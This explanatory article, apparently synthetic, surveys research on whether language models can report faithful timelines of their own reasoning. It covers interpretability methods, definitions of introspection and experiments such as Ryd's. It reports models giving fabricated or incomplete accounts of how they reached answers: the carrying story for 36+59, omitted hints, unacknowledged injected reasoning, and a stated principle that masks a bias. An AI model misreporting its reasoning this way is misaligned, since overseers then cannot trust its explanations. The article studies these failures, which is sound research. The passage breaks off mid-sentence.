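# Training language models to report a timeline of their reasoning, and keeping the reports faithful

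## What a reasoning timeline is and what happens inside the model

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When a user asks how it reached an answer, it usually replies with a neat sequence of steps. A reasoning timeline is a report of this kind. It is the model's own account of the steps that led to its answer, in order, including when the answer became fixed. The term is not an established one, and researchers more often write about self-explanation, introspection or the faithfulness of reasoning.

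A complete timeline would state which intermediate results the model computed and in what order, what caused any switch from one candidate answer to another, and when the answer became final. These are factual claims about a computation, so someone with access to the model's internals can in principle check them. No published study appears to train a model to report its full sequence of internal steps and then check that sequence. The evidence about timelines has to be assembled from studies of parts of the task.

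### Who wants such reports

The demand comes mostly from people who have to act on a model's output. In *Introspective Interpretability*, Belinda Li (2026) describes a language model that diagnoses a patient with acid reflux and a user who wants to know what caused the diagnosis. Specialists have tools to investigate this, but most users can't access them, and the tools usually run on models far smaller than deployed ones. The user can ask the model, but with current models there is no guarantee that the answer matches the process behind the diagnosis. Li proposes training models to give answers that do match. For example, if the model tends to adopt whatever diagnosis the user suggests, even when the clinical evidence points elsewhere, then after successful training its report would mention the user's suggestion as an influence.

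Li sets a demanding standard for a model's reports about itself. A report must agree with the model's behaviour or internals, and the agreement must be causal, so that a change in one changes the other. The model must also have privileged access, meaning that it describes itself better than another model could with the same data and resources. Otherwise, there would be little reason to ask the model instead of an outside observer.

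Li thinks developers would benefit too, because a model that reports its reliance on a spurious cue reveals a fault they might otherwise miss. But Li acknowledges that training a model to explain itself also changes the model, so explanations that were true before training may stop being true. The specialist tools also remain necessary to establish the facts used to train and score the reports.

### Tokens, layers and activations

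Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, which a stack of layers updates in sequence. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes how this list changes across the layers. At the first layer, it encodes little more than the token's identity. By the last, it contains enough information for a fixed matrix to convert it into a score for every possible next token. Along the way, attention components move information between token positions, and other components process the information at each position.

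A forward pass is one run through all the layers, and it produces one token. The model appends that token to the text and runs again, so an answer of two hundred tokens takes two hundred passes. The activations form a grid, where h(ℓ, t) is the activation at layer ℓ and token position t.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from part of this grid. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Gurnee and colleagues demonstrated the difference with a related readout, the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to write later. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the readout whether the task was to name the language or to continue the text. When they replaced the internal pattern for Spanish with the one for French,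 the model named the language as French but still continued the text in fluent Spanish.

Activation patching tests for use directly. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, illustrate it with two prompts, x = "Paris is the capital of" and x′ = "Rome is the capital of". The experimenter runs the model on x but overwrites one activation with its counterpart from the run on x′:

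M(x; h(ℓ, t)(x) ← h(ℓ, t)(x′))

If the output moves from France towards Italy, the activation at that layer and token carried information that affected the answer. If the output doesn't change, the answer may not have depended on that activation, or the model may also have held the same information elsewhere.

### Two orders of events

Events in the grid have two orders, one through the layers within a single forward pass and one along the text, token by token. A report that puts one step "before" another is ambiguous unless the reader can tell which order it refers to.

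Sometimes intermediate values appear through the layers in the order a reader would expect. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and it correctly answered 49 without writing any intermediate steps. At the last token of the prompt, the lens showed 21 reaching the top of the list about 71% of the way through the layers. 42 followed about eight percentage points later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers. Patching experiments confirmed that the values affected the computation at these depths. A timeline reading "21, then 42, then 49" would therefore be correct.

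On factual questions, by contrast, the final answer can become readable at an earlier layer than an intermediate fact it depends on. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied questions that chain several facts together, so that the answer to each supplies the subject of the next. They copied activations into a placeholder in a second prompt and recorded the earliest layer at which the resulting text revealed each fact. On four-step questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer became readable at about layer 4.2 on average, measured at the question's last token. The first intermediate fact became readable later, at layer 19.4 at that same token and at layer 5.6 at the token naming the question's subject.

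Two-step questions showed no inversion. In GPT-J, an older model, the answer to four-step questions appeared at about layer 9.5, well after the first intermediate fact at layer 5.4. An answer that is readable early may also have no influence yet. Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers recall many related facts at once and later layers select among them. If so, a timeline in logical order would misdescribe the process, and one that ranks facts by when they first become readable might too.

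Parallel work also makes computation hard to describe as a list of steps. Adding eight numbers in pairs takes seven additions, but a machine that performs independent additions simultaneously needs only three rounds. A numbered list of the seven additions would give an order to additions that happened at the same time. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) makes the more general point that hidden computation that passes repeatedly through the same layers can evaluate a problem in a number of rounds equal to the problem's depth, while written reasoning that goes item by item needs a number of steps proportional to the problem's size.

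In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, a description of a patient 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests. They asked which one other symptom to check for, and the model proposed visual disturbances. Internally, it had represented both preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that the prompt never named, and disorders of the bile system. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia representation, the model's top suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits a bile disorder. The evidence supports only that both representations were active at once and that one had more influence, so a report that the model considered one condition, rejected it and moved to the other would go beyond the evidence. The case was a textbook one, and the researchers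 present it as a proof of concept.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, divide a model's written reasoning into phases and take activations from each phase at many layers. They train a simple classifier on the resulting grid of phases and layers to tell whether the visible text reflects the computation behind the answer. On the model Qwen3, its balanced accuracy averaged 0.749 over five datasets, compared with 0.655 for the best rival method and 0.5 for guessing. This may be the closest thing to a measured timeline, but it comes from an external classifier and not from the model's own report.

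### Reasoning on the page and accounts given afterwards

Many models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) represents the chain of thought as a series of sentences R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ followed by a separate answer A. Later forward passes read these sentences back, so they can affect A. In *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) conclude that the number of layers limits how many steps a model can carry out without writing them down. Writing down an intermediate result lets the model carry out more steps, because the next pass can start from that result. In one counting task that the survey describes, an attention component attended to the written words "Step 4" to produce "Step 5".

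An account that a model gives after its answer cannot have affected that answer. The model produces the account in new forward passes, which can draw on activations left over from the original task, so the account can be accurate. But the model can also construct an explanation from the question and answer alone, as an outside reader could.

A chain of thought is more plausibly part of the process, but it is not a complete record either. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying out a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven", though the model wrote only the sentence. Later measurements show that in ordinary reasoning too, the model can reach an answer far from the point where the text states it.

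A model may also be unable to put some of its internal activity into words. The representations the lens picks out hold a few dozen concepts at a time and make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). Some information enters this reportable part only when the model is asked for it. When Claude continued a passage with fixed line lengths, it broke the lines in about the right place while the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the readout and the model answered correctly. A report can therefore give the right quantity but a false impression of the form in which the model originally used it.

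### How training shapes a report

A model first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, much of it written by people. Developers then train it further, which is called fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, they supply example prompts with the desired outputs, and training changes the model's weights to make those outputs more probable. Li, Guo and colleagues used this method with explanations E from interpretability experiments, minimising the average of −log p(E | q) over questions q about a model's internals. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own outputs, a scorer (often a second model, called a reward model) rates them, and training makes highly rated outputs more probable. Neither method uses the activations unless someone builds the target text or the score from them. If people wrote the example explanations, the model learns to write explanations like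 people's.

### A worked example: 36 + 59

Lindsey and colleagues give a clear, small example of a timeline that fails. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. To trace the computation, they built a substitute model from 30 million "features", units that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and mapped how the features influenced each other.

The model used two parallel routes, one to estimate the sum and the other to compute its last digit exactly. In the first, features for adding something near 57 fed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which fed into a feature for a sum near 92. In the second, features represented one number ending in 6 and the other ending in 9, and a feature that works like an entry in an addition table turned these into a sum ending in 5. Combining a sum near 92 with a last digit of 5 gave the model's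 answer, 95.

The researchers then asked the model to explain briefly how it got that answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. This is the standard school method, and it gives the right result. Both this method and the traced computation use the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5, but the traced routes have no carrying step and don't handle the ones before the tens.

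Lindsey and colleagues' tracing method gave satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their substitute model captures the original incompletely, so they could in theory have missed a carrying step. But they had causal evidence for the last-digit route. The same addition-table feature was active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of a journal, where the publication year is 1959 plus the volume number. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

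The reply is wrong as a timeline because it describes, in the past tense, a sequence of events for which the researchers found no evidence. It could be excused as teaching, since "how did you get that?" is ambiguous and a person might answer it with a method that justifies the result. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch between the model's explanation and its computation to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through a separate process that shaped its internal routes directly. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) makes the same point and adds that the model had to develop its own strategies for mental arithmetic without such explanations. An accurate timeline for 36 + 59 would describe the model estimating the size of the sum while calculating its last digit, then combining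 the two results shortly before the answer.

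## What makes a report faithful and not merely plausible

The model's story of carrying the 1 in 36 + 59 is plausible to most readers because they would add the numbers that way themselves. It would be faithful only if it matched the process that produced the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers usually measure plausibility by asking people to rate an explanation or by comparing it with a human-written one. The result depends on the reader. A layperson may find a diagnosis convincing because of its technical vocabulary, while a doctor would notice the flawed reasoning. Neither method tests the explanation against the model's computation, so a high score is not evidence of faithfulness.

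A report can also be faithful when the model's answer is wrong, if it accurately describes the faulty reasoning that led to the answer. A convincing explanation that hides the real cause is more worrying. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong, which makes the errors harder to catch.

### Temporal, logical and causal faithfulness

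"Matching the process" can mean several things. Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, distinguish three senses, all applied to the reasoning a model writes before its answer:

- Temporal: does the model keep writing after its answer is already recoverable?
- Logical: do the written premises entail the answer?
- Causal: did the visible steps cause the computation behind the answer?

They give a formula only for the temporal sense. They cut the chain of thought after each step, tell the model to stop and answer at once, and record the result. This is forced answering. If F(x, y₁…yₜ) is the forced answer to question x after t steps, and a* is the correct answer, the commitment point is

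c = min{t : F(x, y₁…yₜ) = a*}

In a chain of T steps (with T above 1) where the model commits to its answer at step c, the share that comes after commitment is (T − c)/(T − 1). Zero means no padding. Chains that never yield the correct answer also get zero by convention, and Parekh and Goyal warn that this doesn't make them faithful. The measure doesn't penalise a model for changing its answer. In one problem, a model first answered 1,200, then subtracted a dragon's reach and corrected its answer to 200. It committed at the correction, so only the restatement after that counted as padding.

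An invented example shows how the senses come apart. Pens cost £2 for three, and a model has to price twelve. It writes:

1. Twelve pens make four groups of three.
2. Each group costs £2, so the total is £8.
3. To check, one pen costs about 67p, and twelve cost about £8.
4. The answer is £8.

Suppose forced answering gives £8 after step 2 but not after step 1, and changing "four groups" to "five groups" makes the model answer £10. The trace is logically and causally faithful. But half of it comes after the commitment point, so it does badly on the temporal measure, where the formula gives (4 − 2)/(4 − 1), or two thirds.

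Now suppose the model writes the same four lines after a prompt that includes an answer key giving £8. The logic is as good as before, but the model answers £8 even when the experimenter changes step 1 to "five groups". The answer came from the key and didn't depend on the arithmetic, so the trace is no longer causally faithful.

A worse model might write only "12 − 3 = 9" and then "9 − 1 = 8, so £8". This method makes no sense for pricing pens, but the trace is faithful in both the temporal and the causal sense if forced answering yields £8 only at the end and changing the 1 to a 2 changes the answer to £7. A supervisor would learn more from this trace than from the tidy one written with the answer key visible, because it exposes the faulty method.

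The causal sense matters most for a reasoning timeline, and forced answering doesn't test it. Parekh and Goyal acknowledge that the method detects when a correct answer becomes extractable, not whether the text produced it. The temporal sense also needs adapting when a model gives its account after its answer, since all of that text comes after commitment. Such an account is faithful in the temporal sense if it puts the steps and the moment of commitment in the right places.

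### Competing definitions of introspection

A report can match the process and still give an overseer no new information if anyone could have guessed it. Li's last requirement, privileged access, would rule out such reports. The idea comes from the philosophy of mind, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates it with the example that you know whether you are hungry without observing your own behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether a model's report must involve similar access to count as introspection.

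In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose a "lightweight" definition: a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. Even this definition excludes many reports. They asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The description listed six stages, from brainstorming to revision, and included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that the model was imitating the way people describe their writing.

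Li's three conditions are stricter, and each excludes a different kind of report. Self-consistency excludes false reports, such as the carrying story. Causality excludes reports that are true but would stay the same if the facts changed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model only because developers trained it to, without inspecting itself. Li also wants causality to work in reverse, so that training a model to say it ignores users' suggestions would make it ignore them. This is more a goal than a test, and Li accepts that the training might instead break the mechanism that produces the reports.

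Privileged access excludes what an outsider could work out, because the rival model in Li's comparison also sees the first model's inputs and outputs.

Lindsey also requires the model to have represented the fact about its own state before or while reporting it, a condition Li leaves out. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" simply because that word is now the most likely. Lindsey's requirement excludes such reports, though the experiments test it only indirectly. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets a similar condition and shows why accuracy can't establish that it is met. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number passes a threshold could be highly reliable without monitoring anything as such. Li sees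 no obvious practical benefit in the extra condition. That seems right for oversight, since a reliable warning is useful however it is produced.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) defines introspection solely by comparison with a third party. A process counts as introspection if it gives information about a model's internal states more reliably than any third party could with equal or less computation and no special knowledge of the situation. The process need not be perfect. The third party may use any method, whereas Li compares the model only with another model. If a probe outperformed the model's own reports using no more computation, those reports would therefore not count as introspection under Song and colleagues' definition, but they still might under Li's.

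### Can a model report its own temperature?

The dispute between the lightweight definition and the stricter one led to an experiment. Comșa and Shanahan had Gemini Pro 1.0 write a sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly each token is chosen, was high or low. They accepted a correct answer as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature had affected the report through the text.

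Song and colleagues object to the lightweight definition with an analogy. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes them and shows them the thermometer. If the person then correctly says they have a fever, this counts as introspection under that definition, though anyone in the room could have read the thermometer.

Their first study tested what the models were responding to. They asked two GPT-4-family models and two Gemini models to write a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or simply a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). Each model then judged its own temperature. The researchers ran every prompt three times at each temperature from 0 to 2, in steps of 0.1. All four models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, so they were judging the style of the text. The subject had a smaller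 effect, though three of the four said "high" more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants.

The second study tested whether models have privileged access to their own temperature. It took sentences generated at low (0.5 or below) and high (1.5 or above) temperatures and compared each model's judgement of its own temperature with other models' judgements from the same prompt and sentence. Accuracy was no better than chance, and models judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models did.

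This is a good reason to reject the lightweight definition, but it is weak evidence about reasoning timelines. Temperature rescales the model's scores after the last layer, so the model never receives the setting as an input and can only infer it from text it has already written. An intermediate sum or a rejected diagnosis, however, can leave traces in the activations. Song and colleagues themselves point to evidence of privileged access in larger, fine-tuned models, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the overall results as mixed.

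### Four hard cases

The definitions matter most where they disagree, or where a report passes an obvious test for the wrong reason.

A model can produce a correct report by guessing the most likely rule. In Li's example, a model says that "Paris" and "capital" influenced how it continued "Paris is the capital of", and that "the" hardly did, an answer it could get from the sentence alone. The report is self-consistent, and if the two words did drive the continuation, it is also true as a causal account. But it fails Li's other two conditions, and Song and colleagues would reject it because an outsider could make the same guess. Singh and colleagues found this problem in practice: classifiers that saw only the input could match models' predictions of labels derived from the models' own activations. A guessed report is harmless to an overseer while the model behaves as expected, but it fails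 when the model departs from the most likely rule, which is when the overseer most needs a report.

A model might instead rerun the task and describe the rerun. Song and colleagues don't count this if the model does it in writing, and neither does Li, because a third party could prompt the model and read the result. A rerun inside the model's own layers is harder to classify. Singh and colleagues hold that it satisfies privileged access but not their condition that the model represent its own states. The classification depends on what an outsider may do, since an outsider could match the rerun by running the model but not by using only a record of its past answers. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) forbid written reasoning in their tests so that models can't simulate themselves in writing.

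A description of a rerun may be a good guide for an overseer who wants to know how the model usually handles such questions, but it is a poor record of a particular incident, because the rerun happens in a different context, with the earlier answer already in view.

The definitions are less helpful when a report is true but omits the decisive cause. For example, a model might accurately describe the clinical evidence it used but leave out the user's suggestion, which was the deciding factor. Song and colleagues' definition doesn't require completeness, so this report could satisfy it. Li's conditions don't require completeness either, although Li's medical example implies that the model should disclose the suggestion.

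Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a report that omits a hint the model used is incomplete, not unfaithful. They gave small models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a different answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning didn't mention the hint in at least 80% of cases. They then sampled repeatedly to see whether any of the samples would mention it. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned it reached nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. When the hint was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, extra samples made little difference. Incompleteness therefore explains the omissions much better for the professor's opinion than for the other hints. An overseer also usually reads only one report, and if it omits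 what decided the answer, calling it incomplete doesn't make it safer to rely on.

The remaining case is a report that was true of an earlier version of the model. Suppose developers train a model to say that it favours short answers, and a later update makes it favour long ones. If the model still gives the old description, the report fails every definition here because it is now false. Before the update, however, a memorised description would be as accurate as a genuine reading of the model's state, so accuracy alone can't distinguish them. Only Li's causality condition and Lindsey's equivalent address this directly, because they require that the report would change with the model. This matters a great deal to anyone overseeing a model that developers keep updating, because last month's accuracy score is little evidence of this month's accuracy unless someone has checked that the reports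 change when the behaviour does.

### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) are strict about omissions. They call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they guided the decision. They don't expect a written chain to record every internal operation, but each step must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the stated reasoning, and no critical cause may be missing. They also want the reasoning to be sound, but are inconsistent about whether it must be. They say soundness is not strictly required, since a model can reason badly, and then list it among the jointly necessary conditions. The nonsensical pen calculation suggests that an account of what happened shouldn't require sound reasoning.

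Barez and colleagues argue that chains of thought often fail to meet these conditions, partly because a model can work along several routes in parallel and one line of prose can describe only one of them. The routes can also be redundant. When researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about √144, it still answered 12. In another case, a model wrote that a triangle's hypotenuse was 16, then used the correct value, 13, in the next step without mentioning the change. Barez and colleagues concede that the evidence on internal mechanisms comes mainly from smaller models.

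They also had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 papers that appeared between April 2024 and June 2025, and estimated that 21.7% of the papers relied on chains of thought as a true account of the model's computation. In medical AI, 14 of 35 papers did. Their conclusion is weaker than their title. They want people to keep using chains of thought for communication and monitoring, but to stop treating them as sufficient evidence without further checks.

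One reply is that the model may need the written steps to solve hard problems. The text is then part of the computation, and Barez and colleagues accept that this may make it more faithful on some tasks than on others. Another reply is to test the model's behaviour instead of its computation. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose changing the factors described as decisive in a chain of thought and checking whether the model's answer changes as the reasoning implies.

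Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, offer the best evidence for this view. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on similar inputs. In their experiment, a model answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer about a slightly different patient, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

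NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 84%, the NSG is 20%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, NSG ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than explanations from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The gap is small but appeared in all five model families, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence of privileged access.

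These averages include some bad failures. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. An overseer who relied on the stated principle would have mispredicted this second choice, which revealed the model's bias.

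A false sequence of steps can also pass a test of prediction whenever the real sequence gives the same answers, which is particularly important for timelines. Someone who believed the carrying story about 36 + 59 would still predict the model's answers to similar sums correctly, because carrying gives the same totals as the model's own method, so detecting this kind of error requires evidence from inside the model.

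## Why models give plausible but fabricated accounts of their reasoning

The carrying story about 36 + 59 was not a freak error. The way developers train language models makes such stories likely, for three reasons:

1. Models learn to talk about thinking from text in which people describe their own thinking.
2. Training rarely rewards a statement for being true of the model's own activations.
3. When a model explains an answer, the finished answer is already in the text it is reading.

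If all this is right, the easiest explanation for a model to produce is the one a person would give for the same answer. That explanation is accurate only when the model worked as a person would, which it sometimes does. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) mentions a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku evaluated floor(5 × √0.64), which is 4, and reported steps that matched its internal computation. But there are objections to each of the three reasons, some of them good.

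### Learning to talk about thinking from people

The word "I" almost always refers to a human author in the text a model first learns from. To predict how a forum post about mental arithmetic continues, the model must learn how people describe doing sums. Its own method helps with that prediction only if it matches what people describe. Later training turns the model into an assistant that also uses "I", but it still describes thought in human vocabulary, which has no stock phrase for estimating a sum near 92 while looking up its last digit.

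Imitating introspection might lead a model to actually introspect. If its processes were close enough to a person's, examining them might be the most efficient way to predict what the person would say. This is speculative, and the arithmetic example counts against it.

There is better evidence that models can describe things about themselves that they did not learn from human text. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reviews studies in which models learned a policy or a classification rule from examples alone and could sometimes state it afterwards. Further training improved this ability. For example, models fine-tuned to make risk-seeking decisions describe themselves as risk-seeking when asked (cited in Lederman and Mahowald, 2026, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*).

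These results show that self-descriptions aren't all copied from people, but not that the model inspected anything. Fine-tuning on risky choices may change the model's general picture of the assistant it is writing for, and that picture could produce both the choices and the self-description. A tendency such as liking risk is also much simpler than a sequence of reasoning steps.

### What training rewards

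Ordinary training doesn't check a model's explanations against its activations. People who rate the outputs see only the words, so they can easily prefer a tidy false explanation to a messy true one. Training on mathematics or code usually rewards the final result.

Models can still develop useful abilities without being directly rewarded for them. A model that detects its mistakes will solve more problems, so training on hard problems might favour some monitoring of its own state. But the model can often find a mistake by rereading what it has written, just as it would in someone else's work.

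Naphade and colleagues tested whether ordinary fine-tuning can produce self-knowledge as a by-product. They took 500 questions from a public dataset and trained the model Qwen3-8B to give arbitrary labels, from a set of 50, as the first or second word of its response. They never trained it on questions about itself. Afterwards they asked it questions such as "What will my first word likely be?", allowing only the 50 labels as answers, and it had learned to predict the labels. So some correct self-reports can appear even when training doesn't reward them. But the model may only have retrieved the label it had learned to associate with each question, and a correct prediction of an output reveals little about how the model produces it.

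Accurate self-report might also emerge with scale. Of the Claude models that Lindsey tested, Opus 4 and 4.1, the newest and most capable, were best at reporting on altered activations. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found a similar trend in six smaller open models from the Llama and Gemma families, the largest with 26 billion parameters. In tests with 1,000 inserted patterns, every model above one billion parameters did reliably better than chance, and accuracy generally rose with size.

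This is a serious objection to any claim that models will always fabricate, but a weaker defence of the accounts they give now. In both sets of tests, models were asked about something an experimenter had inserted into their activations, which is very different from giving an ordered account of their own steps. Larger models are also likely to write more convincing explanations, so readers can't easily tell whether accuracy has improved too.

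### Explaining with the answer in view

A model that explains its reasoning after answering can work backwards from the answer to a justification that fits. For an easy question, that justification will usually sound right.

Reasoning written before an answer can influence that answer, as an experiment in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) confirmed. The researchers inserted made-up snippets into the written reasoning of three models, which processed the snippets as if they had written them. Across 45,000 samples, inserted hints reliably changed the answers, but the models systematically failed to acknowledge this influence when asked about it. Models can therefore give false accounts even when the cause is in text they can reread, not only when it is in activations they can't access.

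### Ryd's experiment

If the three reasons are right, a model should be bad at explaining its reasoning when it has learned a procedure that people wouldn't guess. Emil Ryd tested this in *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* (2026). He trained two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-20b, on tasks they could do in a single forward pass, then asked them to explain how they did them.

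The most useful of the four tasks is Subtracted Table Lookup. The prompt contains two tables, one that assigns numbers to Greek letters and another that assigns colours to numbers. Given two letters, the model must look up their numbers, subtract the smaller from the larger, and reply with the colour that the second table assigns to the difference. For example, if α is 17, β is 5 and the second table lists 12 as green, the correct reply to "α, β" is "green".

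The instructions never mention subtraction, so the model has to learn it from the training examples. Both tables change with every example, which prevents the model from memorising pairs of letters. Ryd designed the task this way so that a model that answers correctly has very probably computed the difference rather than used some other method. If the model's account then omits the subtraction, it fails to describe that computation.

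The other tasks vary in how much the models already knew:

- **Increased Sort:** put four to eight different numbers in ascending order. Ryd included this as an easy baseline.
- **Hot Square Capture:** play an invented game on a 4×4 board, where each player has one piece that moves one square up, down or sideways. A player wins by capturing the other piece, but can do so only when moving from a "hot" square. The hot squares form a chequerboard pattern.
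- **Chess:** give the first move of the solution to a puzzle.

Ryd fine-tuned the models on answers alone, mixed with ordinary instruction data so that they could still hold a conversation. Ryd then gave a third model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the rules and had it grade two kinds of explanation. For "reasoning quality", Ryd asked the fine-tuned model to justify its answer straight after giving it and to describe how the move had changed the board. For "rules correctness", Ryd asked the fine-tuned model to explain the rules of the task in a fresh conversation. Chess was graded only on reasoning quality.

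Both scores compare an explanation with the rules of the task rather than with the model's activations. A high score would show that the model can give a valid reason, but not that it used that reason. Low scores are easier to interpret, because if a model repeatedly answers correctly but states a rule that would give different answers, it isn't describing what it does.

Accuracy rose on all four tasks during training, but the explanations for chess and Hot Square Capture didn't improve. The models made up rules, for example that a move is valid if the square between the two pieces is hot. On chess, Llama gave partly readable but false reasons and referred to pieces only by their squares, while gpt-oss-20b became less coherent as training went on. Ryd concludes that models trained this way can't give a correct reason for their answers, with sorting as a partial exception. However, Ryd mainly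 discusses failures on the two games and doesn't treat the subtraction task separately.

On the sorting task, both models could usually state the rule, although they sometimes claimed to have sorted the numbers alphabetically. Ryd gives this success little weight because the sorted list was in view when the model justified it, and ascending order is an obvious first guess.

Another version of the lookup task confirmed the suspicion about guessing. In Added Table Lookup, the model had to add the two numbers instead of subtracting them. After training, it stated the rule correctly a substantial fraction of the time, which seemed to show that it could describe what it had learned. Ryd later realised that the model had guessed addition at a similar rate before any training, so its correct answers were not good evidence of self-knowledge. Whenever training seems to have produced an accurate report,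 it is worth checking how often the model gave the same report before training.

Ryd then let the models reason in writing before each move, this time training them with reinforcement learning and only on Hot Square Capture. Both models learned to play well, but their written reasoning about the rules was incoherent or illegible, and neither could state the correct rules or give correct reasons for its moves. Before training, both had said they didn't know the game. Afterwards, Llama stated false rules, and gpt-oss-20b still said it didn't know the rules, even though it played correctly.

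Ryd had expected the written reasoning to become coherent and was surprised when it didn't. A commenter on the post was less surprised, because writing "I know the rules" doesn't increase the reward in this set-up. The reward depended on the move, so any text could accompany a good move without lowering the reward. This is a small example of the argument about rewards, which applies even to reasoning the model writes before it answers.

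The same commenter suggested why models can report a taste for risk but not a hidden subtraction. Training can teach a rule either as a trait of the assistant's character or as a pattern unconnected to its character. Risk-seeking is a familiar human trait, so a model trained on risky choices has a ready description for them. Subtracting when two Greek letters appear matches hardly any familiar trait, so the model may learn the pattern without connecting it to anything the assistant would say about itself. Nobody has tested this explanation on Ryd's tasks, but it fits the results.

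### How far Ryd's results reach

The models learned the tasks very narrowly. For example, they often did noticeably worse when the sorting task changed slightly, such as when they had to insert a new number into a sorted list. Ryd suggests that a model with such narrow knowledge may be unable to use it in other contexts, such as answering a question about the rules. Broader training might lead to better explanations.

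The training also damaged the models' ability to explain anything, especially in chess, where training lasted longest. The models tended to answer every chess question with a move, and without the added instruction data they completely lost the ability to justify their moves. Ryd acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell whether a model can't describe its reasoning or can't talk about chess at all. The problem is less severe in the lookup and sorting tasks.

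Another weakness of Hot Square Capture is that it has only 480 positions, so a model might memorize many of the best moves instead of learning rules. Any rules it then reported would still be fabricated, but the experiment would reveal less about whether models can describe a procedure they do follow.

Another commenter objected that both models were small and hadn't been trained to reason. Ryd replied that gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model. The commenter then withdrew that part of the objection and found the results more surprising. The objection about size still holds, because we can't tell from two small models what much larger ones do, especially given the evidence that some kinds of self-report improve with scale. Other commenters expected better results from larger models or from training aimed at explanation. Ryd proposes a training method but leaves it to future work.

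Even with these limits, the study is relevant to reasoning timelines because models had to describe a whole procedure rather than a single fact. They failed in the ways we would expect if models explain themselves mainly by producing likely text. These failures are weaker evidence that a model has no access to its own processing, and other experiments suggest that it has some.

### Some activations are easier to report than others

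Ji-An and colleagues borrowed neurofeedback, a neuroscience method in which people see a live score of their own brain activity, and gave language models a comparable score. Each prompt contained a series of sentences about moral or immoral behaviour, each with a label that the researchers had computed from the model's own activations. The model then had to label a new sentence.

To compute the labels, the researchers chose a direction w, which is a weighted combination of the numbers in an activation. They averaged the model's activations over the tokens of a sentence s, giving h̄(s), and measured how far the average lay along that direction:

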